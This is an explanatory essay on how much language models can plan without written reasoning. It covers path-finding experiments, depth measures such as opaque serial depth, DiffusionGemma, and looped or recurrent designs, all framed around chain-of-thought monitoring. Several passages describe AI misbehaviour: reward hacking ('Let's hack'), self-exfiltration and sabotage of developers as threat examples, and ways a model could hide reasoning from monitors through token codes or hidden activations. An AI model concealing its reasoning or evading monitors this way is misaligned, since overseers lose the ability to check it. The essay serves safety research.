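Myopic training also leaves some planning in place. It rewards a model for predicting "accountant" in order to write "an", because this improves the very next prediction. It would reinforce the "rabbit" features at Claude's line break less, because they mostly help with predictions several words later. But a myopic model could still use the earlier rhyming word when it nears the end of the line, as most of the open models do.

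Later stages of training can restore the incentive to plan. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for its whole answer, so its early words get credit for what follows. Blocking gradients between positions would not change this, because the reward for the whole answer applies directly to the choice of each word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained this way may face more pressure to plan because they are trained on the consequences of their own poor choices.

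### A graph that next-token training cannot solve

Models can improvise rhymes, so rhyming is weak evidence of the most a model can plan in one pass. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced a task that doesn't allow improvisation. Several paths of equal length lead outward from one starting point, like the arms of a star. The model receives the start, a target at the end of one arm, and a shuffled list of the links, and must write the path to the target.

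Suppose the arms are 7–2–9, 4–8–5 and 1–6–3, and the target is 5, so the correct path is 4, 8, 5. All three arms look alike near the start, so a model that doesn't plan has a one in three chance of choosing the right first step. But the path is easy to find backward from the target, because 5 connects to 8, 8 connects to 4, and 4 connects to the start.

Transformers failed at this even after they had fitted the training data. Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing. When the network has to predict 8, the training text already contains the correct 4, so it only needs to find what comes after 4 in the list. They call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat. It works for every step except the first, which is the only one that needs a plan. Once the network uses the shortcut, it gets too little training signal to learn the first step, because nothing rewards it for working backwards through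 the intermediate nodes. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that when the model then generates a path by itself, it is likely to get the first step wrong, which leads to later errors.

To test this explanation, Bachmann and Nagarajan placed the model on a wrong arm, and it followed that arm to the end. They also replaced the answer in the training input with identical dummy tokens, so that the network had to predict the whole path without seeing any of it. This removed the cheat and allowed some models to learn the task, but according to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), the remedy didn't work consistently.

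The failure depends on how the answer is presented in training. The network's architecture does not prevent it from solving the task, so a developer who wants models that don't plan may not be able to rely on this failure. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked only for the first step, so the model had no earlier steps of the answer to use as a shortcut, and found that even a small transformer could learn short versions of the task.

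### Five steps to learn, eight to carry out

Xu and colleagues varied the number of arms from two to ten and lengthened the arms one node at a time. They counted a three-node arm as three planning steps and excluded two-node arms because the answer is then the node next to the target. They trained each model on a single length, using only the correctness of its final answer as feedback. A model passed at a given length if it did significantly better than guessing for at least one number of arms, which is a generous standard.

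| Model | How it learned the task | Most steps in one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Further training | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Further training | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

The far larger models gained at most four steps over the tiny one, and Qwen 2.5-7B gained none. They handled many arms better, but they failed on a graph with only 13 nodes when its arms were six steps long, so the number of nodes wasn't the obstacle. Xu and colleagues could not train GPT-5.4 (March 2026) further, so seven steps is a lower limit for that model.

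Some models could also solve longer graphs than they could learn from. Models trained on six-step graphs never did better than guessing, but some trained on five-step graphs could solve graphs with up to eight steps. When they failed on longer graphs, they often named a node that was on the correct arm but not next to the start. They had apparently traced the path backwards and run out of steps. The small transformer's attention patterns also suggested that it searched backwards from the target.

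Models trained in other ways can plan more steps ahead. Xu and colleagues cite work by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers trained on short and long problems together managed at least 15 steps in one pass, almost without error. Each extra step repeats the same computation once more, so models can learn most of what long problems require from short ones. The limit of five steps therefore applies to training without such help, and the same model family includes models that are much better at finding paths.

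These results also provide less evidence of comparing courses of action than the word "planning" suggests. The network can trace a single chain back from the target without comparing one arm with another. It does work out a multi-step route before taking the first step, which is more than choosing a rhyme involves. But only one route in a star graph reaches the target, whereas a planner in the sense of the maze robot would also have to compare several routes that all reach the exit.

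### What written steps add

Xu and colleagues also trained models to write out the backward path before answering. After 20 training updates, these models solved graphs with 20 steps, the longest in the experiment. Models trained without written steps had solved graphs with up to five. On this task, forbidding chain of thought reduces the planning depth that a model can learn by at least three quarters.

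Comparing models with and without written steps changes two things at once. Writing out the path gives the model more serial computation, because each node it writes becomes input to another full pass. Training on written paths also shows the model the correct method, which the other models had to discover from right and wrong answers. To reduce this second difference, Xu and colleagues taught the small transformer to write the steps, then gradually removed them from its training examples. It then solved six-step graphs with two arms in a single pass, twice the depth it had reached without being shown the steps. Some of the apparent benefit of chain of thought therefore comes from being shown the method.

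Comparisons between released models involve even more confounding differences. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) tested nine leading models, some conventional and some tuned to reason at length, on mathematics, calendar planning, navigation and other problems. These two kinds of model differ in their training as well as in how much they write. Switching off written reasoning in one model, as Xu and colleagues did with GPT-5.4, avoids that problem, but a model that has learned to rely on written steps may do worse without them than one trained without them. The Sokoban agents similarly lost far more performance when researchers erased their memory after training than when they were trained without it.

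Redwood Research's *measuring no cot math time horizon* tests models on easy math problems that they must answer immediately, with no chain of thought. It reports the result as a time horizon, which is the time a person would need for problems that the model solves half the time. The human times are estimates by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, of how long a typical entrant in a school mathematics competition would take, so errors in them carry over into the horizon. To measure how much performance a model loses without written reasoning, one would also need its horizon on the same problems with written reasoning allowed.

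Xu and colleagues argue that models' limited ability to plan without writing out steps helps people who monitor chains of thought, because a model that needs many steps has to write them where a monitor can read them. This holds only as long as developers train models in ways that keep that ability limited. Training on a mix of short and long problems increases it, as does teaching a model to write out steps and then removing them, and a developer might do either just to make answers faster and cheaper.

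## Limiting how much a language model can compute between readable words

A transformer that has to trace a long path does much better when it can write the steps down. Some AI safety researchers therefore want to let a language model plan as far ahead as its task requires, provided that any long plan has to pass through text that a person or a monitoring program can read. This restricts only the computation between written tokens, so it should reduce performance far less than a ban on planning. The approach works only if long plans need the text and readers can tell from it what the model is planning.

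### What written steps add

Suppose a model with 62 layers writes 1,000 tokens before its answer. Each pass through the model can use the token from the previous pass, so the longest chain of computation runs through about 62,000 layers instead of 62. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows which problems a transformer can solve this way, depending on how the number of tokens it writes grows with the length *n* of the input.

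| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Little or nothing more |
| About *n* | Any task for a machine that reads the input once and has a fixed number of internal states |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

The last row includes finding the best policy for a fully specified Markov decision process. A transformer without written steps most likely cannot do this for processes of every size. If the chain of written steps has no length limit, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, according to the summary of known results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

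In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, writing one token for each step of the machine. The token records which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved along its tape. To take the next step, the transformer needs the symbol at the machine's current place on the tape. It finds this place by adding up all the earlier moves, then looks up the last token that recorded a symbol written there.

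The difficulty is that attention computes averages rather than sums. At the *i*-th token, the network gets the position *x* divided by *i*, so the same position appears as a different fraction at every token. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a list of numbers to a fixed length. Applied to the list (*x*/*i*, 1/*i*, −*x*/*i*, −1/*i*), it gives

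(x, 1, −x, −1) / √(2x² + 2),

which no longer depends on *i*. If we multiply two such lists entry by entry and add up the results, we get exactly 1 when the positions are equal and less than 1 when they differ. For positions 3 and 4 the result is about 0.997. A real attention head would have trouble separating that from 1, so the proof assumes an idealised one that picks only the best match. It establishes that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

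The written text thus does the same job as the robot's whiteboard, and an observer who reads it can follow the search.

### Why hard tasks should force reasoning into text

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base a safety argument on the limit to how much a transformer can compute between written tokens. They expect that many of the worst things an AI system could do, such as secretly copying itself to other computers or sabotaging its developers' work, would require it to plan ahead and avoid detection. Such planning needs working memory for intermediate results. A transformer can pass a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing a token, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to appear in the text at some point.

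Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from a propensity to do so. Models often write down reasoning that they could have done silently, and some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how many such cases involved reasoning that the model could not have done without text. The distinction matters because training can remove a propensity but not a necessity that comes from the architecture. For example, a penalty on long chains of thought might teach a model to leave out steps that it doesn't need to write.

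One objection is that the content of the written reasoning might not matter, since meaningless filler tokens produced part of its benefit in some experiments. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that filler cannot replace written reasoning on every task. Suppose someone replaces a model's chain of thought with filler or a copy of the question before the model answers. The original chain no longer affects the answer, so the answer comes from a fixed number of passes. However the model was trained, its accuracy therefore cannot exceed the task's ceiling, their term for the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can achieve.

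One task is to combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, each chosen from a set of 60. If TC⁰ doesn't contain this problem, a transformer that answers without writing intermediate results can get at most one in 60 long sequences right, the same as guessing. He and colleagues trained small transformers, most with four layers, to write the running result after each rearrangement. These models solved sequences of every length tested, from eight to 128, but did no better than guessing when the researchers erased the written results. Models that wrote fewer results than there were rearrangements did not solve the task.

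Nobody knows how well a language model could do ordinary mathematics without a chain of thought. Erasing the chain lowered the scores of open models by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of competition and school problems, but a model trained to answer without a chain might lose less. The theorems concern growing inputs and do not give the length at which a particular network has to start writing. They apply equally to a chain of thought in a private code, since they require only that the chain depends on the right computation.

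### Counting the longest unreadable chain

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, provides a way to compare how much serial computation models can do between readable steps. It treats everything a model computes as one circuit. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The user marks the points that people can read, normally the input and output tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that passes through no marked point.

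The formal definition measures the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network and has a size at most polynomial in the network's number of parameters. Without the size limit, a giant lookup table could make a model with an extremely long hidden computation look shallower than it is. The limit makes little difference for today's transformers, because their inputs are so large that such a table would usually be deeper than the network. Finding the shallowest circuit is practically impossible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the depth of a circuit they already have, which gives an upper bound.

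Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

1. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and then applies a function that turns negative numbers into zero. This takes two operations.
2. In the second, each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights at the same time, adds the products in pairs, adds the two sums, and applies the function again. This takes four.
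3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them up in the same way, but applies no function. This takes three.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Adding 1,000 numbers in pairs takes ten levels, so widening a network adds very little depth.

The same method gives the following bounds for Google's open Gemma 3 models, each at its longest permitted text.

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth, at most |
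|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 layers attend only to the most recent 512 tokens and contribute 169 operations each. The other four attend to the whole text and contribute 181 each at the maximum length of about 32,000 tokens. Reading in a token and choosing the next one take another 48, so the total depth is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490. Doubling the length of the text would add only eight operations. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but 2.6 times the depth.

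### How depth grows in other architectures

The measure is most useful for comparing architectures. Let *L* be the number of layers, *D* the number of values the network stores per token in each layer, and *T* the number of tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that, ignoring constant factors, the bounds grow as follows.

| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer with readable tokens | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
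| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* |
| Continuous latent thought, with *K* thoughts | *L* × *K* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Lasting memory that people cannot read | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* |

In a recurrent network, the longest path of computation can run along the whole text as well as up through the layers. With continuous latent thought, the model feeds its final activations back into the first layer instead of choosing a word. If people cannot read these activations, 1,000 such thoughts multiply the depth by 1,000. The worst case is a memory of activations that lasts from one conversation to the next, because the architecture doesn't limit how many times the model can read an old result, work on it and store the new one.

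Some recurrent networks are shallower than the table suggests. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba, a recurrent design for language models, normally updates its state token by token, but a mathematically equivalent calculation does most of the updating in parallel. Depth is a property of the function rather than of how a computer runs it, so Mamba counts as only moderately deeper than a similar transformer.

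Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in seconds. For Gemma 3, its figures are about 28% higher than the hand-calculated ones. They used it on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The program gave a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. They concluded that mixtures of experts are probably shallower than ordinary models, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the experts. The mixture-of-experts model also had 28 layers instead of 48 and stored 2,048 values per token instead of 3,840, and they evaluated it on 512 tokens rather than the maximum length.

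A later calculation with the same program gave the opposite ranking. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for the 31-billion-parameter version. Much of that may be an artefact. The model's code sorts tokens by expert to save time and then restores their order, and the program counts the sorting as serial computation although the result doesn't depend on it.

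### A standard that developers can apply before training

All these figures depend on which steps count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the user. Sheffield and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a fixed standard. A step counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

1. The model first learned to produce the output by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
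2. The output consists only of tokens that got their meaning from that training or have a clear assigned meaning, such as the token that ends a text.
3. Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.

Training also must not send gradients from later computation back through the tokens. Otherwise it could gradually adjust the tokens to help the next layer, regardless of what they mean to people. Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting measure NLS depth because natural-language-rooted steps separate the stretches of hidden computation.

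The third condition rules out a system that translates its activations into English after every pass and translates them back before the next, using passages long enough to preserve everything in the activations. Such a system is equivalent to one that passes the activations directly. Its English is only a code for the activations, so it doesn't count as readable.

A developer can check all of these conditions from the architecture, the training recipe and the plan for running the model, and so can use NLS depth to decide whether to train the model. Testing how well people can follow the model's reasoning is only possible once the model exists, and there is no agreed set of tasks for such a test.

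The disadvantage of NLS depth is that it does not reflect many effects of training. If reinforcement learning turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the gibberish still counts as readable, as does gibberish that a model learned to imitate from another model. The measure also stays the same when developers train a model to do several written steps in one pass. Xu and colleagues doubled their small transformer's planning range this way without changing its depth, because the model learned to use more of that depth for planning.

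The two measures also differ in how they count. Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so several successive operations can merge into one, and they move some operations in parallel with others. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half of the earlier 4,490 for the same network. Neither figure means much on its own, and they suggest that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of that of a public model. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, width *d* and a text of *S* tokens, they give the approximation

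NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B, this is 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976.

Ordinary growth in model size should weaken the restriction only slowly. Among open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If that continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will double every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000.

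Depth can also come from computations that could not hold a plan. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers without using any learned parameters. This adds 200 operations in each of its 61 layers, or 12,200 in total. Sheffield and colleagues regard the high figure as a flaw in their definition. Even without these operations, though, the model's longest path would still be three quarters as long. They suggest that a better measure might give less weight to long chains that do little computing.

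### A model that revises a whole passage at once

The choice of readable steps matters most for DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google DeepMind. It is a text diffusion model, which repeatedly revises a whole passage instead of writing one token at a time. Each passage is 256 tokens long and starts as random tokens. In each revision, a forward pass gives a probability for every possible token at every position. The program keeps the tokens at positions where one token is nearly certain and replaces the rest with new random ones.

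The next revision also receives a list of numbers for each position, which is the average of the network's internal codes for all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If "cat" has a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, the list is 0.6 times the code for "cat" plus 0.4 times the code for "dog". The model can therefore pass on information about several alternatives that the visible draft doesn't contain.

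Engels and colleagues calculated the depth for up to 48 revisions. If nobody can read what passes between revisions, the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model DiffusionGemma was adapted from. If people can read it, the longest hidden chain covers only one revision, and the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would reduce the higher bound to about a third.

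To find out which figure is more appropriate, the researchers removed most of the information from the averaged lists by keeping only tokens with a probability of at least 3% and spreading the remaining probability evenly over all the others. The model's scores on programming, mathematics and science tests stayed the same. They then examined the tokens that remained when the model answered 800 user prompts. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled a token within ten positions in the final text, so most of the information was a guess at the coming text.

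This is good evidence that the model rarely needs a hidden code, on average. Engels and colleagues list it as an open problem whether the intervention fails on particular tasks. Being able to read a token also does not reveal how the model arrived at it. One prompt asked for the number of perfect squares between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning. The draft first contained the answer 9, but the model then filled in the reasoning below and changed the answer to 8, which a model that writes from left to right could not have done.

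In another case, the model had to write a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate later terms and only then replaced it, so the final text did not show a digit that the calculation required. A monitor would have to read the drafts as well as the final text, which would make monitoring slower and more expensive.

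The drafts can hold two versions of a sentence at once. Early in the squares example, the model gave about equal probability to a one-digit and a two-digit answer, with the words that followed positioned to fit each one. Engels and colleagues compare this to a search that keeps several candidates open, but the two versions differed only in spacing. They found no convincing case where a draft held two sentences with different meanings.

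DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 on tests of how well a monitor can detect what influenced a model's answer. But the answers in these tests ran over many passages, and DiffusionGemma writes passages in order, like an ordinary language model, so the tests give less evidence about what happens inside a single passage.

Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as having high depth, because its averaged lists are not tokens. The two groups disagree about whether interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's internal activations, should count towards readability. If it should, developers could allow deep hidden computation as long as they can translate it. Engels and colleagues translated one model's hidden computation with a simple method, and they are enthusiastic about newer methods that train a network to describe activations in words. Sheffield and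 colleagues doubt that such methods can fully replace readable text, and expect them to work less well on larger models. DiffusionGemma is also a favourable case, because its design keeps the hidden lists close to the codes for ordinary words. Engels and colleagues warn that a different design, or a lot of training by reward, could make the lists much harder to read.

### How much planning fits between two words

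A model with low opaque serial depth may still be able to plan. In the robot's maze of 100 squares, repeated squaring finds all shortest routes of up to 64 moves in six rounds. With gates that take only two inputs, each round needs one level to add pairs of distances and seven to find the smallest of 100 sums. The six rounds therefore need 48 levels, about 1% of the bound for Gemma 3 1B.

A transformer can't use its depth so freely, because the long sums inside each layer take up most of it and training has to discover a suitable procedure. The path-finding tests of Xu and colleagues, in which the best models managed five to seven steps without writing any down, are a better guide to what current models do. But such tests can underestimate a model that doesn't use its full ability or hasn't been trained for the task. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend measuring depth, to find how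 much unwritten computation an architecture allows, as well as testing performance without written reasoning, to find how much of that capacity a particular model has learned to use.

The strategy thus allows short hidden plans and depends on dangerous plans being long. Korbak and colleagues call it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They expect that some will not, especially once people routinely let AI systems carry out important tasks. A model that already controls a company's payments would need very little planning to misdirect a payment.

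Even a long plan might not be visible in text that people can read. The model could write down harmless parts of its reasoning and work out the rest in its activations. It could also use ordinary words as a code. Gemma 3's vocabulary has 262,144 tokens, so each token can carry up to 18 bits from one pass to the next. Tokens in sensible English can carry far fewer hidden bits, but even one bit per token would let a 1,000-token text hide a 1,000-bit message. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that developers could eventually train a model to hide its reasoning in this way, though current models are poor at this when a task requires them to reason in text.

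Language models start out using words much as people do, because they learn from human writing. Later training can weaken this, because rewarding correct answers favours whatever text helps the model reach them, whether or not people understand it. Korbak and colleagues also warn against rewarding a chain of thought for looking good, because the model may then learn to write acceptable reasoning that has less to do with how it reached its decision.

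Rewording a model's chain of thought can test whether it contains a hidden code, since rewording should destroy the code and make the model perform worse. Sheffield and colleagues report that rewording can moderately reduce performance, but sometimes only because it removes expressions of doubt that the model relies on. Anthropic trained an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview on reasoning texts and on reworded copies of them, and both kinds of text worked about equally well. This suggests that the useful content was mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words, though the test would not reveal a code that the model used only rarely.

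Developers could also reword the text while the model is reasoning, so that it has to continue from the new wording. They would have to do this every few steps, because with longer gaps the model could finish some hidden reasoning and state only the conclusion in plain words, and that conclusion would survive the rewording. But the model has to process the altered text again after each change, so frequent rewording would make it much more expensive to run.

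## Looped and recurrent language models, and the price of refusing them

Rewording a model's text does not affect hidden computation, which never becomes text. Two kinds of design increase this computation. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it writes each token. A model with latent feedback passes internal activations from one token to the next, in addition to the token itself. The two designs add very different amounts of hidden computation, though press coverage often treats them as one technique.

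### A loop within a token, and a channel between tokens

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model called Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight distinct layers. It produces each token as follows:

1. Two layers turn the text so far into internal activations.
2. A block of four layers combines these activations with a working state, which starts out as random numbers, and outputs a new working state.
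3. The same block runs again on the new state, and so on for a chosen number of loops. It receives the activations from step 1 every time.
4. Two final layers turn the last working state into probabilities for the next token.

With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The model then resets its working state to random numbers for the next token. Later tokens can use earlier tokens' results, but each loop normally uses only those from the same loop, so the chain of hidden computation does not grow with the text.

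Latent feedback continues the chain from one token to the next. An ordinary transformer discards its last layer's activations once it has chosen a token. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that keeps them, multiplies them by a learned matrix, scales each resulting number by a factor calculated from the new token, and feeds the result into the first layer. The model still writes ordinary text, but each pass also starts from the full internal state of the previous one.

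Opaque serial depth, which counts only the stretches of computation between readable steps, grows with every token because the new model's chain of computation can bypass the text entirely. Wang and colleagues point out that the total chain is no longer than an ordinary model's, which also runs through every token the model writes but passes through readable text each time.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *T2MLR*, use a narrower channel. Their model passes the output of a later middle layer to an earlier middle layer at the next token. For a hypothetical 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens, the designs compare like this:

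| Design | Longest hidden chain, in layers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 60 |
| All layers run twice for each token | 120 |
| Layer 36 feeds layer 25 at the next token | 12,048 |
| Last layer feeds the first layer at the next token | 60,000 |

A small change can turn a looped model into one of the much deeper designs. Huginn normally stores a separate record of every loop for use at later tokens. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues tried keeping only a few records and overwriting the oldest. If there is room for four, loop 5 overwrites loop 1, loop 9 overwrites loop 5, and so on up to loop 29. The first loop at the next token then uses a result from loop 29, which gives that result another 32 loops of processing. Sheffield and colleagues note that the depth of this variant grows with the number of tokens. The change did not lower Huginn's score on a conversation test. Huginn was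 trained without overwriting, so it could not have learned to use the longer chain, but a model trained with it might.

### What looping gains at equal size and at equal compute

Looping looks best in comparisons between models with the same number of parameters. Geiping and colleagues trained a second version of Huginn that runs the middle block only once. After each version had trained on 180 billion tokens of the same data, Huginn with 32 loops solved about 9% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the single-pass version solved about 2%. On a harder set of science questions, the scores were 29% and 27%. But Huginn used far more computation per token, so the comparison does not show whether looping is a good use of computation.

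The finished Huginn model scored at least 35% on the mathematics problems with 32 loops and zero with one. This is little evidence of what a model without loops could do, since Huginn had learned to rely on them.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced *Ouro*, a family of looped models that shows the same pattern at larger scale. Its models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion on many tests. They run four loops, so the larger one does roughly as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters. Looping therefore saves more parameter memory than computation. In controlled experiments, looping did not increase how much knowledge the models could store, so the paper attributes the advantage to better use of that knowledge.

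Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, held computation fixed instead. They compared an ordinary 20-layer model with looped models that also run 20 layers per token but reuse some of them. From 116 training runs, they fitted the formula

L = E + A (N₁ + r^φ N₂)^(−α) + B D^(−β),

where *L* is the prediction error, *N*₁ the number of parameters that the model uses once per token, *N*₂ the number in the block it runs *r* times, and *D* the number of training tokens. The remaining letters are fitted constants. If φ were 1, repeating a block would be as good as adding new layers, and if it were 0, repetition would be useless.

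The measured value of φ was 0.46. The four-loop model has four layers that run once and a block of four that runs four times. It therefore has the capacity of about 4 + 4^0.46 × 4 ≈ 11.6 ordinary layers but takes as much compute to run as 20. A looped model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary one with 580 million but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion. At equal training compute, the looped model's loss was 0.05 to 0.08 higher than the ordinary model's, so the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct tokens was about 5 to 8% lower.

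Better designs can reduce this loss. When Schwethelm and colleagues added parallel channels that carry information between loops, φ rose to 0.65, and the two-loop model matched or beat the ordinary one at some training budgets. They did not give the ordinary model the same improvement. Training only the last few loops, a common shortcut that Geiping and colleagues also used, lowered φ to 0.38.

Other comparisons at equal compute disagree about whether looping helps. In *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026), ordinary mixture-of-experts models performed best, followed by looped mixture-of-experts models, ordinary dense models and looped dense models. But *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) found that looping reduced both the training data and the total training compute needed to reach a given quality. Its models were trained on much more text than would be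 optimal for their size, as developers often do to make a model cheap to run. When additional text brings little improvement, extra loops may be a better use of compute. The results can therefore all be correct, and how much performance a developer loses by not looping depends on how they would otherwise use the compute.

According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), each additional loop also delays a model's output by the time of one full pass through the repeated block, and standard implementations must store the attention records of every loop. The added delay and memory use discourage developers from using many loops, whatever they think about safety.

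### What passing states between tokens gains

Latent feedback adds little computation because it reuses activations the model already needs for the current token. Cai and colleagues' channel adds at most about 8% to the computation per token, and Wang and colleagues' adds less than 1%.

In their main comparison, Cai and colleagues trained models with about 136 million parameters on ten billion tokens. An ordinary transformer averaged 42.8% across seven tests, and their best model, which passes states through only six of its 30 layers, averaged 44.1%. A model that ran all its layers twice averaged 43.0%, and one that ran its middle layers three times averaged 42.7%, although both used more computation per token. These differences are small, and the researchers leave measuring how much scores vary between training runs to future work.

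Developers can also add the channel to an existing model. Cai and colleagues did this to a 1.7-billion-parameter model and briefly trained it on mathematics. It then solved 39.9% of a set of school problems and 18.0% of a harder set. The same model, given the same training without the channel, solved 35.8% and 12.8%.

The main drawback of feedback is slower training. An ordinary transformer processes all the words of a training text at once, but with feedback each word needs the state computed at the previous word. Both groups approximate this by processing the whole text several times, each time using the states from the previous round, shifted along by one word. Cai and colleagues' training took two to four times as long, and they report that an ordinary transformer trained for the same time can do better than their small model.

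Wang and colleagues reduced the extra computation by training normally at first and adding feedback only in the last quarter of the run. Training their one-billion-parameter model took 1.28 times the computation of ordinary training on 400 billion tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after further training to follow instructions. The model had three attempts at each problem in the two programming tests.

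| Test | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Feedback model, channel off | Channel on | Channel on, prompt read twice | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 68.4 | 67.9 | 71.0 | 71.8 | 70.1 |
| Competition mathematics | 46.4 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 44.9 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 40.3 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 41.7 | 41.9 |

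Switching on the channel gave a clear improvement only in school mathematics. When the model also read the prompt a second time, it beat the ordinary model trained on the same data by 1.4 to 3.4 points.

Wang and colleagues describe the benefit of latent feedback as roughly equal to training on 1.5 times as many tokens. A developer who refused latent feedback and trained on more text to catch up would need about 1.5 times the original compute, while the feedback model needs 1.28 to 1.5 times. On these figures, refusing latent feedback requires at most about a sixth more training compute. The disadvantage would be greater for a developer who has run out of good training text. Nobody has published such a comparison for models of the size that leading companies train.

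With latent feedback, the model also often reached an answer in fewer written steps before instruction training and without worked examples in the prompt. This fits Wang and colleagues' expectation that the model would keep intermediate results in its activations instead of writing them down. The effect would leave a monitor less to read, but it was weaker after instruction training, probably because the model then imitated fully written solutions.

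### Small recurrent solvers

The largest reported gains from recurrence come from small networks trained on a single kind of puzzle. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which Guan Wang and colleagues published in 2025, has 27 million parameters and two recurrent parts that update at different speeds. After training on about 1,000 examples per task, it solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus and found the shortest path in 74.5% of large mazes. A transformer of similar size that answered in one pass solved none of the Sudokus or mazes.

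Later work attributed most of the model's performance to repetition rather than to the two-speed design. The ARC Prize Foundation re-analysed the model on a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Training it to improve its own answer over several rounds raised its accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the two-speed design added about three percentage points. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model then replaced both parts with one two-layer network. A seven-million-parameter version with attention solved 74.7% of the Sudokus and 85.3% of the mazes, while a version without attention solved 87.4% of the Sudokus but none of the mazes.

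The one-pass transformer also did far less computation, so its score of zero does not show how a much deeper network without recurrence would do. The recurrent model may not have learned a reliable method either. Zirui Ren and Ziming Liu reported in 2026 that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model could fail on a Sudoku with a single empty square and sometimes got stuck on a wrong solution, behaviour they describe as guessing.

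### Whether the gain comes from planning

None of these comparisons shows that the gain comes from planning. They measure how many answers are correct, and extra serial computation can improve answers in many ways, such as by helping a model do arithmetic, combine facts or keep track of a changing situation. Cai and colleagues' clearest success was in tracking. Their four-layer model learned to track long sequences of rearrangements of five objects while looking up a code for each result. Neither an ordinary transformer nor a purely recurrent network of the same size learned to do this.

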